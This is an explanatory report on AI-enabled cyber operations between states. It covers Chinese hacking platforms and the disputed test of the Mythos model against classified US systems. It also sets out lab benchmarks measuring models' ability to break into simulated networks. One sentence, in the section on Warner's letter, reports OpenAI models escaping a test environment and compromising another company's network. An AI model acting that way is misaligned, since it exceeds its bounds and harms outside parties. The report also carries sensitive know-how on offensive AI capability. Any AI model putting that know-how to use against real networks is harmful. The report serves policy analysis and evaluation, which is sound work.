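# AI-enabled cyber operations between great powers and the exposure of government systems to foreign AI models

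## How states break into each other's networks, and what AI models add

AI-enabled cyber operations are intrusions into computer networks in which an AI model does some of the work human hackers used to do, such as finding software flaws, writing code to attack them or running stages of a break-in. States have spied on each other through computer networks for decades. Capable AI models raise the questions of how a rival state could use them against government systems and when foreign states could first have done so. The answers matter for cyber deterrence, the effort to discourage attacks before they happen.

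### Why states break in

States break into foreign networks to steal information, to gain a foothold they can use for disruption later, or to cause immediate disruption.

States routinely break into each other's networks to steal information. To gather intelligence, Chinese state groups mainly seek long-term, unnoticed access to the government and infrastructure networks of rivals such as the United States, Japan and Taiwan, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Bloomberg Law's *China Says It Found Evidence of US Cyber Attack on State Agency* (2025) reports that in October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), its civilian intelligence service, accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of hacking the mobile phones of staff at China's national timekeeping centre from 2022 and using stolen logins to enter the centre's computers from 2023.

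The best-known case of a foothold is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that took control of devices such as routers to get into American infrastructure. According to a speaker at a U.S. congressional hearing, the NSA, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and other agencies assessed that the group was preparing for destructive attacks in a crisis or war with the United States, rather than seeking quick theft or immediate damage. American officials still see Chinese activity in general this way. Chris Butera of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, repeated this view in October 2026 in a statement that appears in The Vanguard USA's *FBI seizes Integrity Tech tools amid Flax Typhoon advisory*.

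In a recent case of disruption, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards tampered with the controls that keep equipment at American water and energy sites within safe limits, according to a US government advisory updated in July 2026. The newsletter writer cyberwarrior76 cites the advisory in *Cyber State of the Union*.

Governments tolerate the theft of secrets more than they tolerate footholds in infrastructure or sabotage. Every large state spies, so none has much interest in a rule that would bind its own agencies, and international law has no general ban on peacetime espionage. Stealing files also leaves the victim's systems running. A foothold in a water utility has little intelligence value, and its obvious use is to harm the public. Severe sabotage can count as a use of force. But a defender who finds an intruder often cannot tell which purpose the intruder had. *China's Telecom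 Forward Base* (2026), an opinion essay in Small Wars Journal, gives the example of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside telephone and internet carriers, whose access would serve for intelligence in peacetime and for disruption in war. The essay's larger claim, that this follows from a deliberate Chinese doctrine, is open to dispute, but the overlap is not, because someone who controls a carrier's equipment well enough to copy traffic can usually also interrupt it.

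### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions follow similar stages, whatever their purpose. In reconnaissance, the attacker searches the target's internet-facing machines for a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up that an attacker can use. The attacker gets in with an exploit (code that uses a vulnerability to produce an effect, such as control of a machine) or by tricking an employee into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Once inside, the attacker sets up a way to return and spreads from the first machine to the ones that matter. The attacker then steals data or, if the aim is sabotage, waits for the time to act.

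The case against Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company with government contracts, shows all of these. According to Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks* (2026), the company's scanning tool probed one Taiwanese university in August 2022 and another in March 2023. Attackers broke into both soon afterwards and installed ordinary remote-connection software to keep their access. A second tool got into networks through deceptive emails and fetched further malware, which either gave the company's clients remote control or searched for particular files and sent them out. The US Justice Department has confirmed about 20 Taiwanese universities as victims.

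Some of these stages have always needed more skilled people than others. Scanning has been automatic for years. Integrity's scanner, in use since at least 2017, held more than 1,300 test scripts, which a machine can run against any number of addresses. But attackers needed skilled people to find unknown vulnerabilities, write reliable exploits, and move by hand through unfamiliar networks without setting off alarms, and the supply of those people limited what they could do. The FBI and its partner agencies described the Integrity intrusions as automated scanning combined with "hands-on exploitation techniques". China has tried to train more hackers. Dakota Cary, who studies China for the security company SentinelOne, told Infosecurity Magazine that the country had spent a decade building training facilities for hackers and promoting hacking competitions.

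The scarcest product of this skill is the zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker. Even a careful defender can't install an update to fix it, as they could for a known flaw, because no update exists.

### A campaign before AI agents: QScan and QTRouter

The clearest example of how far a state could get without AI agents is a pair of platforms, QScan and QTRouter, whose internet domains the US Justice Department (2026) seized on 26 August 2026. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable machines and attacked them. QTRouter relayed the attackers' traffic through other people's devices to hide that it came from China. The FBI told Greig (2026, *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve*) that the seizure stopped both platforms from working because the seized domains were written into their code.

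Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, a company founded in 2018 whose hackers called themselves QTFY, built the platforms. The most detailed account of the group is *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory by the FBI, the NSA and the Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF), part of US Cyber Command. QTFY's members included former soldiers of China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), who used their old contacts to win work. As of June 2026 the company had business ties with two MSS units and several larger Chinese security firms. According to Greig, an FBI affidavit names the MSS and the PLA as the platforms' main users, and the FBI believes QTFY also had customers outside the government. *The infrastructure quartermaster*, by Black Lotus Labs at the US network company Lumen, which had tracked the operation for a year,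 calls it a "quartermaster", meaning a supplier that many hacking teams share.

QScan's central server handed out small tasks to a pool of leased machines, most of them outside China, and a second server collected the results. The system held more than 200 ready-to-use exploits, and on a single day in 2024 it processed over two million scanning and attack tasks. The results went into a database that grew over nearly a decade, so when a new vulnerability became public, the group could look up who was running the affected software. QScan also found badly secured home routers and cameras, which QTFY took over and added to QTRouter. An attacker could then reach a victim through an infected device nearby and appear to be a local user.

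The agencies published a sample of what the group did. The entries that identify an American public body as the target, with outcomes where the US government has given them, are these:

| Date | Target | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Department of Energy | Scanning | No entry |
| July 2019 | An election system | Scanning | No entry |
| August 2019 | Justice Department, Federal Reserve, NASA | Exploit for a known flaw | No entry at NASA; no breach alleged at the other two |
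| March 2020 | Department of Health and Human Services | Scanning | No entry |
| July–August 2021 | A state government | Exploit for a known flaw | Not stated |
| September 2024 | Three Department of Energy laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, the Health Resources and Services Administration | Zero-day exploits | Intrusions at all five |
| February 2026 | A state government | Exploit, through QScan | Not stated |
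| February 2026 | A water district | Not stated | Not stated |
| March 2026 | The Senate | Scanning | No entry |
| June 2026 | An election system | Scanning | No entry |

The Justice Department initially misstated which agencies had been hacked. Its release of 26 August listed NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate among the "victims". Two days later, the department changed the word to "targets" and explained that the affidavit alleged break-ins at only some of the agencies, according to *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese* (Vicens and Satter, 2026). NASA had kept the attackers out by installing the fix in time.

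So in this record federal agencies withstood scans and, at least at NASA, an exploit for a known flaw, but were breached through zero-days. The record is only a sample and cannot include break-ins that nobody noticed, but it suggests that QTFY had scanning capacity to spare and lacked new exploits. It got exploits from people, and its members traded them, along with access to networks that others had already breached, in a freelance market of Chinese hackers. They also played the attacking side in Chinese exercises that test domestic infrastructure, and they used the zero-days in September 2024 directly after one of these exercises. Against less well-defended organisations, the group sometimes did great damage without an unknown flaw. In April 2025 it got into an American biotechnology company through a flaw in file-transfer software. In the largest theft on the agencies' list, in May 2024,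 it used one exploit for a common network gateway to take data from more than 300 organisations worldwide, including US defence contractors, financial institutions and universities.

Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes QScan as industrial-scale reconnaissance, built by human engineers years before anyone thought of giving the job to an AI agent (Lee (2026), in *Dark models*). That is right about its design, but the agencies add that QTFY had been "heavily researching and integrating AI into their processes" over the previous two years, without saying what the AI did. Counting back from August 2026, that period began in August 2024, a few weeks before the zero-day intrusions. The theft from 300 organisations came earlier, so it is the safer measure of what people could do with ordinary automation.

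Networks of this kind can also run for years. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, counts three botnets (groups of infected devices under one controller) that the United States has disrupted since December 2023, all used by Chinese state hackers. The first had run for nearly two years when it was disrupted, and another for more than four. A sister network of the first has more than doubled in size since that disruption. *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation*, by Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, reports that this sister network looks for vulnerable systems shortly after a flaw becomes public, and that its most prominent targets are the US military and associated bodies.

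### What Taiwan's counts measure

Taiwan publishes the most quoted figures on the volume of Chinese attacks. Its National Security Bureau, the main intelligence agency, counted an average of 2.4 million attacks a day in 2024 on the government service network, which links agencies and carries services such as tax payments, up from 1.2 million in 2023. CNA's *Daily cyberattacks on Taiwan government double in 2024* reports that the network's defenders detected and blocked most of the attacks. For 2025 the bureau reported 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day, this time on critical infrastructure in nine sectors, including government agencies, hospitals and food, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

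Lee treats the 2.4 million and the 2.63 million as one rising series, but the bureau gave the two numbers for different sets of networks. The 2025 report has its own figures for the earlier years, 1.23 million in 2023 and 2.46 million in 2024, which are so close to the older figures that the two counts may overlap heavily. Both sets show attempts doubling in 2024, and the newer set shows growth of only about 6 per cent in 2025.

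A single attempt is a minor event. The bureau also recorded 906 actual cases of cyberattack in 2024, up from 752 the year before, and government agencies accounted for more than 80 per cent of them, according to National Technology's *Chinese cyberattacks on Taiwan double to 2.4 million daily attempts in 2024*. At 2.4 million attempts a day, the government network faced almost 880 million over the year, or about a million for every case, though the ratio is rough because the cases include private companies. Attempts doubled that year while cases rose by a fifth. QScan alone ran two million tasks on one day in 2024, but its targets were all over the world and its "tasks" are not the same as the bureau's "attempts". Some attacks are also not meant to break in, and in the bureau's breakdown for 2025, floods of traffic meant to slow or stop a service made up 21 per cent of Chinese operations.

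The counts therefore measure how much hostile automated traffic reaches Taiwan's networks and is logged there. They are a poor guide to how many intrusions succeed, and they do not show whether the intruders used AI.

### What AI models could change

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date. How a state can use a model depends on how it gets access to it. Users reach a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor what they do and cut them off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's knowledge. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) defines weights as "the numerical parameters that encode what a trained model has learned". Its example of an open-weight model is Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which announced the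 model on 16 July 2026 and released the weights eleven days later. Independent measures place Kimi K3 within one generation of American frontier models. If a hacker runs such a model on private machines, the developer cannot ban the hacker's account or filter the requests.

An AI model by itself only produces text, including code. To attack a network, it needs an agentic offensive framework, which is software that links AI models to hacking tools and lets them carry out stages of an intrusion with little human input. Attackers used one against Taiwan's government in July 2026.

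How much such systems add depends on whether they can do the work that older campaigns had to wait for people to do. QTFY got the exploits used to break into federal agencies through years of contacts, trading and exercises. Can a model find unknown vulnerabilities and write working exploits well enough for a state without those people to get similar access?

Chinese botnets already look for newly disclosed flaws soon after the news is out, so AI can save attackers little time on reconnaissance. Building the exploit and working inside the network after entry take longer. The open questions are how much AI agents can shorten that work and whether defenders would still have enough time to install a fix.

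A scanner can probe millions of addresses in a day, but until now a person has had to follow up promising openings, choose where to go next and recognise what was worth taking. If AI agents can do that too, one team could be inside more networks at the same time.

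## What happened when a frontier model was tested on classified US systems

In the spring of 2026, US intelligence agencies ran an American frontier model called Mythos against some of their own most sensitive computer systems, and it found flaws within hours. An unnamed US official has confirmed this. A stronger claim, that Mythos "broke into almost all" classified systems, rests on one senator's account of what a general told him. Many people concluded that a rival state with an equally good model could break into the same systems, but that depends on the senator's claim and several other assumptions, few of which are established.

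### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic, an American AI company, introduced Mythos in early April 2026 but did not release it publicly because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, the first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and about 200 organisations in 15 countries had joined by late May. These organisations used a version without the safeguards that Anthropic later put on Fable 5, the public version of the model.

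By late May, Anthropic had reported more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities found with Mythos. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* reports that the network company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them serious, and that its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. The companies using Mythos were searching their own code and had engineers on hand to check the results, which made their task much easier than an attacker's.

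The intelligence agencies also worked with Anthropic through Glasswing, according to a 23 June Associated Press (AP) report published by KIRO 7, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. No official has given the date of the agencies' test, but they probably ran it between April, when Anthropic introduced the model, and 11 June, the date of the first public mention of the test.

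### From a private conversation to a headline

General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, spoke privately to Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Everything the public knows about that conversation comes from other people.

On 11 June Warner told a public Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI and economic growth that, according to the head of the NSA, Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* (Paganini, 2026) wrongly places the remark in an Intelligence Committee hearing, which makes it sound like testimony on secret work. The record of the hearing, *AI and the American Dream* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), lists four witnesses, one from a trade association and three from policy institutes, and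 Rudd was not there to correct the wording.

The Economist then quoted Warner's sentence in an article about US restrictions on Anthropic's models, to illustrate how powerful AI had become. The article estimated that China was probably about a year behind. On 20 and 21 June, social media users turned the quotation into claims that the "NSA confirms" a breach, although the agency had said nothing. Shashank Joshi, the magazine's defence editor and the article's author, responded on 21 June. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Joshi wrote that it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally, that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", and that the article should have had caveats. The word "surely" indicates that Joshi was making an inference about the test, and Joshi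 cited no inside knowledge of it.

On 23 June the unnamed official told the AP that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The White House and the Defense Department did not immediately answer questions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026).

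Further evidence, from a weaker source, is an update attributed to The Economist and copied out by a user of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. In it, a US official says that Warner misunderstood Rudd, who did use the "hours, not weeks" wording but was talking about a red-team test, an authorised attack on one's own systems to find their weaknesses. It's unclear what Warner misunderstood, because he mentioned the episode while arguing for more testing of AI models and so presumably knew that it was a test. He may have got the scope wrong, or taken "found a way in" to mean "got in".

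### Finding, exploiting and breaking in

A flaw that a model finds may turn out to be a false alarm, or to sit where no attacker can reach it. Exploiting it takes code that works on the real system with its other protections in place. Breaking in means using that code to gain access the attacker didn't have before. Each step can fail after the one before it has succeeded. The accounts of the Mythos test support different steps:

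| Account | Finding flaws | Exploiting them | Breaking in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner, citing Rudd, 11 June | Implied | Implied | Yes, "almost all" systems, in hours |
| The Economist's article | Quotes Warner | Quotes Warner | Quotes Warner |
| Joshi's correction, 21 June | Implied | Implied, with the help of other tools | Not to be taken literally |
| US official to the AP, 23 June | Yes, within hours | Not necessarily within hours | Not mentioned |
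| US official in the later update | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Warner "misunderstood" |

The official who spoke to the AP did not deny that Mythos exploited the flaws. The model might have needed days to do so, or the agencies' own testers might have exploited the flaws it found. There is also no reason to think Mythos was incapable of exploiting them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had already judged Mythos substantially more capable at cyber attack than anything it had tested before, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). So Warner and the official could both be roughly right, if Rudd meant that within hours the model had found flaws that testers could use to get in.

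Some press accounts mixed the two versions. TechRadar reported that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in nearly all classified systems within hours, which neither Warner nor the official cited by AP had said. It combined Warner's claim about the number of systems with the official's statement that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities. The official spoke only of "certain vulnerabilities" in highly sensitive systems and did not say how many systems had them.

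Taken at face value, Rudd's contrast between weeks and hours implies that human testers would also have got in, only more slowly. That is evidence that the model speeds up work skilled people could already do, but it doesn't show whether the model can get into systems they can't.

### What the agencies have not disclosed

Nobody has said publicly which systems the test covered. Warner's "our" could refer to the whole government or to the systems Rudd is responsible for, and Tom's Hardware took it to mean the NSA's own in *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems*. IBTimes UK reported more narrowly, in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, that the model got into nearly every classified system it was tested against. That reading is more plausible, because the agencies could hardly have tested every classified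 system in the country in about two months. Even so, the significance of the result depends heavily on how many systems were tested.

It is also unclear whether the systems were live. Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* describes the test as an attack on replicas of classified networks but cites no source for this. The Next Web describes agencies testing their own classified environments. A replica could reproduce the software but lack the users, monitoring and accumulated mess of a working network.

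Mythos's starting access matters even more. If the testers gave it a network account, the programs' source code or a map of the machines, they did part of an attacker's work in advance. A second Hacker News user summarised the episode as testers who already had access to the classified side working faster with Mythos. Another user replied that this was nowhere near what the journalist had written. The summary is only a guess about how such a test would work, though a reasonable one.

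The results may also have depended on the people on both sides. Adrian Sanabria, a security expert quoted in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), saw considerable evidence that Mythos needs an expert to direct it before it finds significant problems. The NSA has some of the best experts in the world. No source mentions whether security staff were trying to detect the attack, and some red-team tests aim to find as many flaws as possible, with nobody trying to stop them. Detection matters because a spy who finds a flaw in an hour but sets off an alarm has usually failed.

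By early December 2026 no agency appeared to have published a fuller account.

### Networks with no connection to the internet

The most sensitive US networks are separate from the public internet, so QScan, the Chinese scanning platform, could not have reached them. Jake Williams, another expert IANS quoted, called the attack surface of classified networks (the points where an attacker can try to get in) "ridiculously low because you first have to get on the network".

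To get onto a classified network, an attacker needs an insider, a compromised supplier or an infected device carried inside. In 2008 a flash drive brought malicious code onto the US military's classified networks, as the Pentagon disclosed two years later. A model that finds software flaws could help a hacker get into a supplier's computers, but it is much less useful for recruiting an insider.

An intruder who gets into an isolated network would also struggle to use an AI agent there, because agents normally rely on a model in a data centre and couldn't reach one outside the network. The intruder would have to bring the model along, and the strongest models need far more computing power than an intruder could smuggle in. An ordinary program with fixed instructions could be used instead, but it would lack the ability to adapt that makes an AI agent valuable. The agencies avoided this problem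 because they could give Mythos whatever connection the test required.

Isolation does much less to stop an attacker from *finding* flaws. If a classified network runs software that anyone can obtain, a rival can search its own copy at home for as long as it likes. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the argument is that models do best on widely used software because it resembles their training data, and worst on industrial controls and custom-built systems. Classified networks have custom software, but they have common software too. In November 2026 the NSA's internal classified network went offline, and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed urgent updates to PHP, a programming language that runs roughly 70 per cent of websites. AI had helped to discover the two PHP flaws behind the updates, CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage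 linked to software vulnerability* reports. (The NSA itself described the outage as a "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance.)

The outage also shows why finding flaws quickly burdens the defender. Clayton said that some systems did not restart as expected after the updates, and an intelligence official told CBS News that the volume of changes can overwhelm ageing equipment. Aaron Turner, also quoted by IANS, recommended extreme isolation for any classified system whose owners can't update it as fast as AI may deliver exploits. Those systems rely mostly on isolation for protection, and an attacker who gets past it may find old flaws still in place.

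### Could a rival with an equal model do the same?

A commenter on Hacker News put the popular inference bluntly. If Mythos could break into almost all classified systems in hours, then other American models and large open-weight ones could do it too, perhaps in twice the time or in days. For a rival state to repeat the result against the real networks, all of these would have to be true:

1. Mythos got into the systems, or at least found flaws that would let an attacker in. Only Warner's second-hand account supports this directly. The AP's official confirms that it found flaws.
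2. The model made the difference, and the NSA's experts, tools and inside knowledge did not. Nothing public establishes this. Sanabria's observation and Joshi's caveat both point the other way.
3. The rival has a model as good as Mythos at this work, with no safeguards in the way. This was unproven in June. More than 100 security experts and executives told the US government that Mythos was "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and building exploits, and many said that they regularly used other models, including open-source ones. They were arguing for the government to lift its June order against foreign access to Mythos, so they had a reason to play down its lead, but they also use these tools for a living.
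4. The rival can reach the systems. Williams's objection applies here, and the test is no evidence either way, since the agencies were attacking their own networks.
5. The flaws are still there when the rival arrives. The purpose of Glasswing was to find flaws so that their owners could fix them, so the agencies have presumably started on the ones Mythos found. How quickly they can finish is another matter, as the PHP updates suggest.
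6. The rival can work without being caught. No source covers this.

Only part of the first condition is established, which is too little to support the inference. It would be just as wrong to conclude that the systems are safe. A foreign service that already has an insider or a device on the network has met the fourth condition by other means, and a model that cut weeks of searching to hours would be a real gain for it. Government networks connected to the internet meet the fourth condition from the start. The federal agencies that the Chinese group QTFY breached in 2024 were on such networks, where the other conditions matter more than isolation does.

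### Warner's case for mandatory testing

Warner raised the test to make a point about American law, which had not required Anthropic to withhold Mythos or to let the government try it. Anthropic chose to do both. In the longer quotation that Virtual Uncle gives, Warner said "thank God it was Anthropic" and warned against depending on voluntary tests when the next such model might belong to "a less ethical CEO".

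The argument continued an earlier one. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that let the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if their developers agreed. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Warner that the order "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). On 11 June Warner cited the Mythos test at the banking hearing.

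His case does not depend on the disputed words, because a model that finds flaws in sensitive systems within hours is reason enough for the government to want to see it before everyone else does. The secrecy around the test weakens his case more, because Congress and the public can't weigh the result without knowing what the testers did. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators made the case again in a letter to the administration, published as the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They wrote that a rigorous system for evaluating frontier models needs a basis in statute, and asked whether independent experts could take part. They did not mention the classified test, and instead illustrated the danger with a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised another company's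 network.

A testing law of this kind would bind American developers, but it would not require a Chinese company to show the US government anything before releasing an open-weight model. The senators themselves worried that unpredictable American rules would push customers towards Chinese models. Early testing could give the agencies time to repair flaws that Mythos can find today and a foreign model may be able to find later.

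## What laboratory tests show about AI models as attackers

Laboratory results are easier to interpret than Mythos's discovery of flaws in classified systems, because testing laboratories publish their test conditions and the intelligence agencies have not published theirs. However, the laboratories' targets are only simulated networks or single programs. The main government testers are AISI in Britain and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026 an American model became the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a weak company network. By December two newer models were breaking into a much better protected network in every run they finished.

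### Three ways to measure hacking skill

The simplest tests are short, self-contained problems. Testers hide a piece of text behind a weakness in a program or website, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. AISI has about 95 of these "narrow tasks" at four levels based on human experience. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* breaks down a subset of 70. People with a technical background but little security knowledge can usually solve 18 of them. Another 25 suit people with one to three years in security, 19 suit those with three to ten, and 8 call for more than ten. The tasks cover finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and working out what a program does without its source code.

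A model could solve every narrow task and still fail in a real network, where an intruder has to link many steps together. To test this, AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for measuring attack skill. The best-known, "The Last Ones", represents a company with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The model starts inside the network without login details and must reach a protected database and steal its data. The designers planted a chain of weaknesses that leads there in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The steps fall into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), so testers can score a model that stops partway. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A run of that size cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

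*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, tested one skill in more depth, writing exploits for well-defended software. It used 41 real flaws, all reported since 2024, in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and several other browsers. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of them. The model gets V8's source code, a short description of the flaw, and the V8 developers' fix. It then has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool.

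Earlier benchmarks often counted crashing a program as success, but an attacker wants to control it. Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench therefore scores 16 separate abilities in five tiers. At the bottom, the model only has to make V8 run the faulty code. It then has to trigger the flaw, gain some control over V8's memory, get past the barrier that V8 puts around that memory, and finally run code of its own choosing. A program marks the results using random values that change each time, so a model can't pass by printing the expected answer. V8 keeps its usual defences but runs outside the browser. Chrome puts a further barrier between V8 and the rest of the computer, so full control in ExploitBench is one part of taking over somebody's machine.

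ExploitBench gives the model the published fix, so it measures how well a model can turn a fix into an attack before everyone has installed the fix. The benchmark provides little evidence about how well models find zero-days.

### Scores from April to September 2026

The April results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and Lee and Brumley. The May result comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the July results from a joint assessment by AISI and CAISI (2026), and the September score from Goryachev (2026). Mythos Preview is the first version of Mythos, and GPT-5.5 is an OpenAI model. A dash means these sources give no figure.

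| Date | Model | Expert-level narrow tasks solved | Complete runs of The Last Ones | Average steps, of 32 | ExploitBench flaws taken to full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | — | None | 16 | — |
| April | Mythos Preview | 73% | 3 of 10 | 22 | 18 of 41 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 71% | 2 of 10 | — | 1 of 41 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | — | 6 of 10 | — | — |
| July | Leading American models | — | Up to 7 of 10 | 28.5 | 20 of 41 on average |
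| September | GPT-6 Astra | — | — | — | Overall score of 100% |

No model could complete an expert-level narrow task before April 2025. A year later, two models solved about seven in ten, and by May 2026 Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in the suite on every attempt. Narrow tasks had become too easy to distinguish the best models from each other.

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded from AISI's April results that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. Sceptics made a similar point against Anthropic's warnings about Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The two models were close on AISI's tests. In Digital Watch's comparison on expert tasks, GPT-5.5 led by 71.4 per cent to 68.6, a smaller gap than the one between Mythos Preview's own two scores, 73 and 68.6.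 In ExploitBench, however, Mythos Preview got full control on 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 on one, and only when GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's own software. Lee and Brumley tested GPT-5.5 as a publicly deployed model, so its safeguards may have held it back. The gap still suggests that in April the two models differed most at the hardest part of exploit writing, which AISI's tests hardly measured.

The gap didn't last. In July the leading American models averaged full control on 20 of the 41 flaws. Their overall ExploitBench score was higher, at 76.2 per cent, because it also counts partial progress, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 4 September, scored 100 per cent, up from 78.5 per cent for the model before it. A perfect score should mean full control on all 41 flaws, so this test has nothing harder left for newer models.

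Models were also getting better at The Last Ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result in July, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and that both nearly completed the attack. The target in AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", is a company's industrial control equipment, the kind of system that runs a power station or waterworks. Mythos Preview failed it in April, getting stuck in the office part of the network. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in May.

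### Zero Energy, a range without a planted path

AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the US security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate zones for office work, administration and research. Its defences are stronger than those of The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way through them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models received one instruction, to gain administrator control of the research zone, with no guidance on how to do it.

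AISI spent five months on the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, among the best models in July, failed every time. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

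How the models worked matters at least as much as the score. They formed ideas about how the defences behaved, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired tools when the existing ones didn't work. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. A model can get far in The Last Ones by recognising familiar weaknesses and linking them, but Zero Energy required some original research.

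Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an error in the range's set-up let the models reach internal systems they should first have had to break into, though they still had no login details. The result therefore shows what the models can do after gaining a first foothold. AISI plans to correct the error and test starting positions both outside and inside the network.

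The result bears on OpenAI's September announcement that Astra met the "Critical" threshold in the company's own safety rules. A model meets that threshold if it can either produce working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. The Zero Energy runs are close to the second condition, although the target was a simulation. Evidence for the first is thinner. GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days in OpenAI's own tests. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular set it tasks against current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. It did much better than an earlier model at the easy, medium and hard levels, but neither model solved a task at the top level, "Elite".

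### How fast the ability doubles

AISI also tracks the length of task that a model can complete on its own. It defines length as the time a task takes a person, which it measured with experts for over a third of its narrow tasks and estimated for the rest. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

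In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, using the trend since late 2024, it revised this to 4.7 months, or about a sixfold increase per year. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend predicted, and in May AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

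AISI changed its method for the latest version of the estimate, from July. It had limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare old and new ones fairly. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI raised the limit to 50 million and found that the best models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did, so the trend over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper. Dividing the 4.7-month doubling time by 1.6 gives just under three months, though this is only a rough conversion because the 4.7-month figure covers a longer period.

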